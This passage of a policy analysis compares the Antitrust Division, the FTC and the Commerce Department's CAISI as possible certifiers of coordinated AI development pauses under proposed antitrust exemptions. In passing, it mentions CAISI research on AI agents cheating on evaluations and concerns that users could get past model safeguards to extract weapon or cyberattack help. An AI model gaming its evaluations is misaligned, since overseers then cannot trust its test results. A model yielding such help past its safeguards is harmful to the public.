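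The sponsors' descriptions are milder than this clause. Their press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), mentions delays in deploying high-risk models but not in training them. The one-page summary lists boycotts and market allocation as still illegal, yet the bill's explicit ban on them applies only to the information-sharing clause. The drafters may have limited the ban because a joint delay is itself a limit on output, and labs that agree to offer a new model only to trusted customers at first are refusing to supply everyone else. Just Security describes such a staged release as one use for the bill, because it would give Chinese labs less to copy. Another would be an agreement to give the government more than 30 days to test new models before release.

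The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company being sued has to prove that it qualifies. It must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill allows. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct.

Companies would find this hard to rely on. Subscribers like the four whose suit the Associated Press reported in September could still sue, and a judge would rarely dismiss the case at the outset, because the defense depends on evidence about motive. The plaintiffs' lawyers would get to read internal email. If an executive at the first company had written that the halt would also give the sales team time to catch up, a jury might have to decide whether that purpose was insubstantial. Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse of the exemption "highly unlikely". That may be right, but the safeguards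 also leave an honest company unsure until the end of a trial whether it is protected. A certificate could settle that question before the halt began.

The Department must withhold the notices from the public and may use them only in connection with an injunction. There is good reason for secrecy, since a notice might describe how a model could help someone build a weapon. But customers and smaller rivals would not learn of a halt unless the companies announced it, whereas the Division publishes its business review letters. Read literally, the limit on use would also keep prosecutors from using a notice in a criminal case, even if the companies had lied in it.

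**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block an injunction if the companies fail to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the covered risks, even if the companies' motives are good.

The bill otherwise omits most of a certifier's work. No government official has to find that the danger is real before the companies act, or consider whether a narrower halt would be enough. The Department cannot object that a halt adds too little safety to justify the harm to customers. Notices also do not expire, so companies could still rely in 2032 on a notice they filed in 2027 if the risk it named remained.

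### A technical question for antitrust lawyers

To win on the ground of increased risk, the Attorney General's lawyers would have to forecast how a halt would affect the danger from AI. They would know how to prove the antitrust violation, but forecasting AI risk is a different kind of work.

In the running example, the companies would argue that a halt gives them time to build safeguards before the next models appear. The government might reply that Chinese labs will keep training in the meantime. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had narrowed from 12 to 18 months to between four and six, according to Just Security. A six-month halt could use up that lead. But Meserole blamed distillation for part of the narrowing, and Chinese labs might also slow down during a halt because they would have no newer American models to copy.

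To choose between these forecasts, a judge would need to know how much Chinese progress depends on copying and how quickly the American companies can make their models safe. The Division's economists have methods for predicting how a merger will affect prices, but no comparable methods for answering these questions. Outside experts could testify, but they disagree about the answers too, and a halt might end before the court heard their testimony.

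The word "overall" makes the court's task harder. The covered risks include both China's development of threatening AI and help with a biological weapon. If a halt raises the first risk and lowers the second, the court has to weigh one against the other, and the bill doesn't say how. That is more a judgment about national priorities than a technical finding. The word "overall" also gives an administration that opposes any slowdown an argument it can use in almost every case, because a halt by American labs nearly always helps foreign labs to some degree.

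Losing would have fairly mild consequences for the companies. The court could order them to stop coordinating, but each could still decide alone to keep waiting. They would lose their immunity only from the date of the injunction, so they would apparently owe no damages for the months before it.

### The Latta amendment and the defense bill

Latta had offered an earlier version on June 18 as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), the House's annual defense bill. The two texts share most of their language but differ on who oversees a joint delay and by what standard.

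| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff-Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
| Protected conduct | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating on a delay or agreeing to one |
| Who can seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
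| Grounds for it | The agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The companies fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or the conduct is likely to increase risk overall |
| Effect on damages | The agency's determination removes the whole exemption | An increase in risk removes only the immunity from an injunction |

Latta's standard suits antitrust lawyers much better, because they decide every week whether companies are restraining competition unreasonably. But it would give the companies less certainty. If either agency determined that they had acted unreasonably, they would also lose their defense against private suits, even if no court had agreed. The amendment also may not have protected a pause. A judge could read it as covering companies' discussions of a delay but not the delay itself. The waiver that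 Amodei requested in September was similarly for "conversations."

Schiff and Banks offered a similar amendment to the Senate's defense bill on July 13, 2026. It kept Latta's wording on exchanging information but dropped the FTC, so notice would go only to the Attorney General. According to that day's *Congressional Record*, the Senate ordered this and the other 107 amendments submitted that day "to lie on the table", meaning it had not yet acted on them. Ten days later the two senators introduced the separate bill, which for the first time explicitly protected agreements to delay.

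According to Gold, senators had secured an exemption in the defense legislation, but it did not become law that autumn. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By then, the House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Congress had still not enacted a final version in early December, and the exemption protects no one unless that version includes it.

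### Little expertise in AI

The Division's leaders have shown interest in AI collaboration but have not explained how they would judge it. Omeed Assefi, its acting head, told an audience in April 2026 that his team discusses the subject "every single day", Semafor reported. He was open to "creative solutions" and "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", as long as the Division could keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. He declined to assess a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying, and said only that the Division monitors the field.

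The Division eventually said more about cybersecurity when it and the FTC declared in April 2014 that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of threat information. Companies still worried about private suits, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. A Just Security article recommends similar guidance for AI as a first step.

Supporters of the Division can point out that its lawyers are rarely experts in the industries they investigate. The lawyers have relied on economists and outside specialists in cases about airlines, search engines and concert tickets, and they could ask CAISI about a model's test results. That help would probably be enough to evaluate an agreement to share threat information.

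A pause is harder to certify because the Division would have to decide, perhaps within days, whether a test shows a real danger and whether a halt would reduce it. The Division has no laboratory to repeat the test, so it would depend on what the companies, their evaluator or another agency told it. The Schiff-Banks bill would not require it to consult CAISI. The sponsors' press release names CAISI as a body through which companies might coordinate, but the bill does not mention it.

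### Prosecuting what the Division has cleared

An office that has approved an agreement has a reason to overlook problems with it later. If the three companies turned their halt into a cartel, the Division would have to tell a court that it had misjudged them, and their lawyers would read its certificate to the jury. Precedent would also help the companies. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself against a criminal charge by showing that the government's regulations had misled it about what was illegal.

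The Division has shown that it can reverse a position. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineering association that writes the technical standards for Wi-Fi, that it did not intend to challenge a new policy on patents. In September 2020, under another president, it sent a second letter warning that the first had become outdated and that people were misusing it. But that reversal followed a change of leadership and a dispute about patent policy, and it did not require the Division to admit that it had approved a cartel.

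The problem is smaller for conduct that the companies never disclosed. A certificate for a halt would not cover price fixing, so prosecutors could charge it without disowning the certificate. Congress could also reduce the problem by having one group of lawyers review agreements and another investigate them. The Schiff-Banks bill largely avoids the problem because the Division approves nothing. Even so, companies that had filed a notice and heard no objection for two years would surely tell a jury so.

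### Control by the Attorney General

The Assistant Attorney General works for the Attorney General, and the President can dismiss either of them for any reason. Assefi took over after Gail Slater left less than a year into the job. Semafor reported that Slater was forced out after lobbyists close to the President's movement had gone over the heads of the antitrust staff, including in a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. The Department settled that case on terms that critics called too generous. A group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law. Assefi said he was "very proud" of the settlement and, when asked about lobbying, said "Lobbyists weren't created in 2025". Critics had made similar complaints about the Department's 2025 settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise over its purchase of Juniper Networks.

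The Attorney General also acts as a certifier under an older law, the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970. The Act lets two competing newspapers in one city combine their business operations and set prices together if they keep separate newsrooms. A new arrangement needs the Attorney General's written consent, which requires a finding that one of the papers is failing. Congress therefore had the Department weigh competition against another goal, the survival of a second editorial voice.

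The two Detroit dailies applied in May 1986. An administrative law judge heard the evidence and recommended refusal at the end of 1987, but Attorney General Edwin Meese approved the arrangement in August 1988, days before he left office. Opponents sued, an appeals court deferred to Meese's judgment, and in November 1989 the Supreme Court split four to four, which let the approval stand. The process took three and a half years, and the outcome depended on one official's judgment.

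Defenders of the Department would answer that someone accountable to voters should make a decision as large as halting AI development, and that the Attorney General answers to an elected president. They can also point out that under the Schiff-Banks bill, an Attorney General who dislikes a pause has to persuade a judge to stop it. But with certification, a halt would be unprotected until the Attorney General approved it, so an official who wanted to prevent one could leave the application unanswered. If Congress chose the Department as certifier, it would at least need to set a deadline for decisions, require published reasons, and let the companies appeal a refusal.

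## The case for the Federal Trade Commission and the loss of its independence

Until June 2026, the FTC was the obvious alternative for a member of Congress who did not want to leave antitrust certificates to the Attorney General. It enforces much the same law as the Antitrust Division, but five commissioners run it, and a statute barred the President from dismissing them over policy. The Supreme Court has now struck down that protection, so the case for the FTC depends more on its powers, some of which the Division lacks.

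### Five commissioners and two missions

Congress created the FTC in 1914 as "an independent, multimember body of experts", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Slaughter v. Trump*. The President nominates its five commissioners for seven-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and chooses one as chair. The terms end in different years, so a new president normally inherits most of the members. No more than three may belong to the same party.

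Supporters thought this structure made the FTC steadier than the Justice Department. The Technology Policy Institute's *You're Fired* cites the think tank's earlier argument that a bipartisan agency changed its reading of antitrust law less than the Department did when a new president took office. Companies in a long safety agreement would value that stability, because they might sign under one president and need a renewal under another.

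The FTC also protects consumers from deceptive business practices. William Kovacic, a former chairman, told an August 2026 conference that no other federal body handles competition, consumer protection and data protection together, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report: The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

That second mission could help the FTC deal with cheating on a halt, which would be a problem for the Justice Department because it is not an antitrust crime. Suppose the third company in the running example announces that it has stopped training and then trains in secret. If customers chose its products partly because of the announcement, the FTC could sue it for deception.

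Recent rulings have made such a case harder. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) held in a case against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, that the FTC must bring deceptive advertising cases in federal court rather than before its own judges. The Third Circuit had already held that the FTC cannot go to federal court over conduct that has ended, which could rule out a suit there against a company that cheated during a three-month halt and finished before anyone noticed. Neither ruling binds federal courts in California, where several leading labs are based, but a company that loses before the FTC's own judges can appeal in any circuit where it does business.

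### Power to study the industry

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to answer written questions and hand over documents, even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A year later its staff reported that the deals could give cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information, and could require developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's computing services. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

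A certifier could use this power to estimate how a halt would affect competition. It could also order American developers outside the agreement to disclose how close they are to the same dangerous capability. But the 2024 study took a year, and a certifier might have only days. It would do better to study the industry before any company applied and keep the results up to date.

The agency also has technologists. It appointed its first chief technologist, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, in 2010, and in 2023 it created an Office of Technology to help its lawyers with software, data security and AI. These technologists could read training records and tell a lawyer whether a company had really stopped training. But the FTC would need biologists and secure facilities to find out whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

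### Nonprofits and the limits of its jurisdiction

The FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division* notes that the agency has referred requests involving certain nonprofits to the Justice Department for this reason.

Most leading AI developers are for-profit companies, including Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that has a stated social purpose but can earn profits for its shareholders. The limit matters more for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and for outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In the running example, the evaluator decides when the halt begins and ends. If the evaluator kept raising the standard for resuming because one company had asked it to, the certifier would need the evaluator's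 records and a way to penalize it.

An industry group would have more trouble avoiding the FTC's jurisdiction. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC Act covers a nonprofit association that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members, which probably describes the Frontier Model Forum. The Act excludes common carriers such as telephone companies, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the exclusion does not cover their other businesses.

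Congress could close these gaps with a sentence or two in the exemption. Whichever agency it chose as certifier, it would also have to name the FTC Act, because the FTC brings its competition cases under that Act's ban on unfair methods of competition. An exemption from the Sherman Act alone might leave the FTC free to sue.

### Advisory opinions

Since 1962, companies have been able to ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on something they plan to do. The procedure resembles the Justice Department's business review, and the two agencies decide between themselves which one handles a request.

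The commissioners vote on an opinion if the question is new or important enough, but the agency's staff write most opinions. If the companies disclosed everything and relied in good faith on a Commission opinion, the FTC promises not to take action over what they did before it withdrew the opinion. In a staff opinion, the staff say only whether they would recommend a case, and the commissioners may disagree. Neither kind of opinion binds courts, states or private plaintiffs.

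In *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*, Parisi (2025) counted 134 public opinions on competition, 119 of which concerned health care. The other 15 dated from 1984 to 2013. The FTC therefore has extensive experience with doctors who want to negotiate jointly with insurers, but its opinions show little experience with technology companies.

Two of those 15 are still useful for AI. In 2013 a group of money-transfer companies wanted to build a shared database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or their contracts. The staff saw little reason to object, because an outside party would hold the data, participation was voluntary, and each company would decide for itself whether to hire an agent on the list. AI companies could use the same design to warn each other about customers they had banned for seeking help with weapons.

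The other opinion, from 1995, is less encouraging for a pause. A body that accredits career schools wanted to withdraw accreditation from schools that charged too much. The FTC cited *Professional Engineers* and refused to accept that competition over tuition was "unwise or dangerous". The commission would presumably give the same answer to companies that called competition over AI dangerous, unless Congress changed the law.

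The FTC's rules are another obstacle, because the agency ordinarily gives no opinion if reaching one would require testing or an extensive investigation. It would decline to give an opinion on the halt in the running example, since the danger can be judged only by testing a model. Its staff also do not routinely check what applicants tell them, cannot compel outsiders to help, and usually take at least several months.

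Parisi compares this procedure with Australia's. The competition agency there can authorize an agreement between competitors, protecting them from legal action, if the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Outsiders can comment on a draft decision, and the agency generally has six months to finish, though it can grant interim permission much faster. In March 2020, within days of a request from supermarket chains, it let them coordinate on supplies. Australia's experience shows that a competition agency can act as a certifier if a statute gives it two things the FTC lacks, the power to protect companies from legal action and a standard broader than competition.

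### Its record with export associations

The FTC has also administered an antitrust exemption for more than a century. Congress created the exemption in the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 to help American exporters compete with foreign cartels. Under the act, competing companies may form an association that sets export prices and divides up foreign orders. The association may deal only in exports, and it may not restrain trade inside the United States or the exports of an American rival.

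An association must send the FTC its founding documents and the names of its members and officers within 30 days of forming, and update them every year. This is a notice system, so the association needs no approval. If the FTC suspects that an association has broken the limits, it can investigate and recommend changes. If the association refuses to make them, the FTC can refer the matter to the Attorney General.

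At first the FTC interpreted the limits generously. In a 1924 letter to silver producers, it said that an association could even make agreements with foreign competitors, as long as the agreements affected only foreign markets. The United States Alkali Export Association, formed in 1919, later divided world markets with British and other foreign chemical producers. The Justice Department sued in 1944, and the association argued that the FTC had to investigate first. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1945, and in 1949 a federal judge found that the association had violated the Sherman Act.

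The Justice Department also brought the next major case, against phosphate exporters who had set prices on fertilizer that American foreign aid was buying for South Korea. In *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Association* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover those sales, because American taxpayers paid for them.

This record suggests that an agency can hold a cartel's paperwork for years without stopping the cartel. It is weaker evidence about how the FTC would perform as a certifier, because Congress never asked it to approve the associations and gave it no power to punish them. Registration also did not protect exporters abroad, as the European *Wood Pulp* case later showed. When Congress created antitrust certificates for exporters in 1982, it gave the work to the Commerce and Justice Departments, not the FTC.

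### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The 1914 Act let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative Republican commissioner, to resign, telling him that their minds did not "go along together" on the agency's policies. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him. After Humphrey died the next year, his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

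In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power because its work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", or similar to the work of courts and Congress. Dozens of federal agencies came to have similar removal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

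President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to reinstate her. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and took the case.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person. Roberts argued that the President needs subordinates because he cannot carry out the laws alone, and that he can answer to voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them.

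Roberts then wrote that the FTC acts as an executive agency when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court. He said an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. In another case the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

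The FTC has no such tradition. Certifying safety agreements would probably be an exercise of executive power too, because each certificate would take away other people's right to sue. Congress therefore cannot restore the commissioners' protection from removal by writing it into an AI exemption. Whether Congress could protect the members of a new body with narrower powers is a separate question.

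### Two Republicans and three empty seats

In April 2025 the Senate confirmed Mark Meador, a Republican, by 50 votes to 46 along party lines. He joined Chairman Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, another Republican. Holyoak left that November to become interim US attorney for Utah, and nobody has replaced her or the two Democrats.

President Trump nominated David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car accessory company WeatherTech, for one of the open seats but withdrew the nomination in November 2026. He then chose Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Mufarrige would be the third Republican. The limit on party membership prevents the President from adding a fourth but does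 not require him to fill the other two seats.

The two sitting commissioners have already followed the President's lead on AI. In December 2025 he directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Within days of the *Slaughter* decision, the commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement asserting that the FTC Act could override some of those laws. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) finds that the statement closely tracks the administration's wider AI agenda.

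The President issued his order six months before the ruling, which supports the law firm Weil's view in *Same as the Old Boss* that the White House already had significant influence over the agency. The commissioners may also have agreed with him about state laws. The reason hardly matters to a company that needs a certificate, because the President opposes an AI slowdown and the chairman has said he distrusts companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time.

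### What votes and dissents can still do

At the August conference, Slaughter said that removal protection had let commissioners decide without fearing for their jobs and had kept members of the minority party on the commission. The majority had to answer their objections, which she said improved its decisions and made them more likely to survive in court. The dissenters also published their reasons, so judges and Congress could see what the majority had rejected. Jon Leibowitz, a former Democratic chairman, said that lawyers at the Antitrust Division surely argue just as hard, but that the public does not see those arguments.

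Other speakers doubted that these benefits depended on the removal clause. Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican and former acting chair of the agency, attributed them mostly to custom, and said some of those customs had begun to break down under President Biden. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, pointed out that many executive agencies work well under leaders the President can dismiss.

A president could choose to keep a bipartisan commission, but custom did not stop the dismissals in 2025, and a commission with no Democrats has no member with a partisan reason to object. Republican commissioners can still disagree with each other in public, and a recorded vote still shows who was responsible. This is more of a check than the Justice Department offers, but it is a weak one when the President can dismiss commissioners for how they vote.

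A dissenting commissioner also needs information. During her brief reinstatement, Slaughter learned of the chairman's new rule barring staff from communicating directly with the other commissioners. If that rule applied to certificates, a commissioner who doubted the evaluator's test could not ask the agency's technologists about it directly. Congress could guarantee every commissioner access to the staff, as Slaughter recommends, without changing the President's power to dismiss commissioners.

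The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority, so that the agency could act only with a vote from the minority party. For safety agreements, Congress might require four of the five commissioners to approve a certificate. Because no more than three commissioners can belong to one party, the President's allies could not approve a favor for a friendly company on their own.

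The same rule would make a pause easier to block. A president who opposed one could leave two seats empty so the Commission could not reach four votes. Andrew Gavil, a law professor and former FTC official, warned the conference that presidents or senators could exploit a quorum requirement (a minimum number of members who must take part) in this way. Slaughter responded by suggesting a default rule for an agency without a quorum, such as blocking all mergers, which would pressure the President and the Senate to fill the seats. For a pause, refusing certification by default would reward a president who opposed it. Automatic approval would let companies halt without review, which defeats the purpose of having a certifier. A temporary certificate of perhaps 30 days would be a reasonable compromise if the companies could show a failed test from an outside evaluator.

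From January 2027, a Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm more Republicans unless the President also nominated Democrats. This would give it only a little leverage, because the FTC's present quorum rule requires only a majority of the sitting commissioners, so Ferguson and Meador could keep deciding cases by themselves.

Kovacic described one possible future in which presidents rarely use their new power because they want courts to trust the agency's judgment, and another in which presidents of both parties dismiss any commissioner who gets in their way. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, already expect enforcement to respond more to changes of administration. A change of party could even leave the agency with no commissioners. Slaughter gave the example of a Democrat who wins the 2028 election and faces an entirely Republican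 commission. If its members resigned or the new president dismissed them on January 20, 2029, companies whose certificate expired that week would have nobody to ask for a renewal.

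## The case for the Commerce Department and its AI standards center

The Commerce Department employs people who test AI models, whereas the Antitrust Division and the FTC would have to rely on others to determine whether a model is dangerous. Commerce's AI standards center, CAISI, is the civilian federal body that examines frontier models before release, and it could repeat the test that a coordinated pause depends on. Commerce can also restrict a model through export licensing, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, and it has issued antitrust certificates to exporters since the 1980s.

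### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after an October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release and agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing the models' risks.

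President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

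The center kept testing AI models even though it was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, as Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

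In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the President told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and restore its earlier initials, CAISI.

### What the testers could tell a certifier

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model whose safeguards block questions about pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, which a thief or a clever user might extract. Testers with only the public version can't tell whether that information is absent or blocked. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

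In the running example, CAISI could repeat the outside evaluator's test on the first company's model and judge whether the result shows that the model could enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon. It could then test the second company's nearly finished model. If that model lacked the capability, the certifier would have a reason to ask for a narrower halt. The center has also published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, so its staff know some of the ways results can be misleading.

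CAISI examines foreign models too, and its findings would help a certifier decide whether a halt reduces the danger. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. If a Chinese open-weight model already gives the same help with a weapon, a halt by three American companies achieves much less. CAISI can check this without anyone's permission, but it has no such access to models that foreign labs are still training.

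### Ten million dollars and no statute

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If one specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overhead, the full $10 million would pay for 33 people and no computing power. A certifier that had to answer applications within days and then monitor each halt for months would need several times as much.

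The center also has no statute of its own. It depends on the Secretary's decisions and yearly appropriations, so a new Secretary could shrink it or give it other work during a certified halt. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need. He did the same with an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire.

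Money would not immediately fix the turnover among the center's directors. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November. The three companies in the example could easily have dealt with three different directors during a single halt.

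### OpenAI's plan for a tester without a veto

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI become the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The company asked Congress to establish the center permanently, fund it properly, and let it hire faster and offer competitive pay. The director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet official. Other agencies would lend the center people, data and classified computing.

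Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The center would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify outside assessors and set the standards for them.

Those last powers would be useful to an antitrust certifier. In the running example, the certifier could require a CAISI-approved outside evaluator. OpenAI also asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from accidents. It does not ask for protection for a joint pause, and says no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

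Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, marked up the plan line by line in a document also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues that the mandatory evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases, because a developer can go ahead if the evaluation is late. A delay in certification would have the opposite effect, because companies that want to halt together have no protection until the center finishes.

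Khan's other main criticism is that researchers lack agreed methods for measuring loss of human control or AI that improves itself, and that methods are unsettled even for biological and cyber capabilities. Any certifier would face this problem. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop some of the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Congress could limit certificates at first to dangers that CAISI can already test for, and add others as the methods improve. An agreement to halt development because of self-improving AI would then have to wait, although many supporters of a pause worry about that danger most.

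### A small role in the June order

The White House did not adopt OpenAI's plan. On the day OpenAI published it, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which does not mention CAISI. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified way to measure what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

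Commerce is only one of the offices the lead agencies must consult. An earlier draft of the order had them consult NIST's director, but the signed version has them consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" that director, according to the lobbying firm BGR's note *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would also have allowed 90 days of government access, compared with 30 in the signed version.

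SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) describes the difference as a choice between civilian scientists and the NSA. In practice CAISI has kept a part in testing under the order. The administration has not published the framework, and groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If Congress made Commerce the certifier, it would have to say whose measurement prevails when CAISI and the NSA disagree about a model's cyber abilities. The order's benchmark does not cover the biological capability in the running example, so CAISI would have no rival under the order in measuring it.

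The order also says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. An antitrust certificate would not conflict with that, because any company could release a model without one. Companies would need a certificate only if they wanted antitrust protection for working together.

### How Commerce took two models off the market

On Friday, June 12, ten days after the President signed the order, Commerce imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic. Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. Export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*,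 2026). Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it turned off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

Officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic answered that other models on the market could already do what the government had seen, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The dispute was about the first of the certifier's five questions, whether the danger is real.

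Commerce changed its decision twice in less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes him as writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product will reach someone who should not have it. The bureau is the part of Commerce that licenses exports. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says that Anthropic had worked with the Department on the review.

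A supporter of Commerce could say that it acted within days, which is faster than a business review letter, and that it listened to the company and corrected itself. But the government did not publish the June 12 order when it issued it, and the later explanations were too brief to show another developer what evidence would satisfy the Department. The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because Lutnick applied technology-transfer rules to people who were only using the technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a Biden-era rule would have given Commerce a specific control on model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

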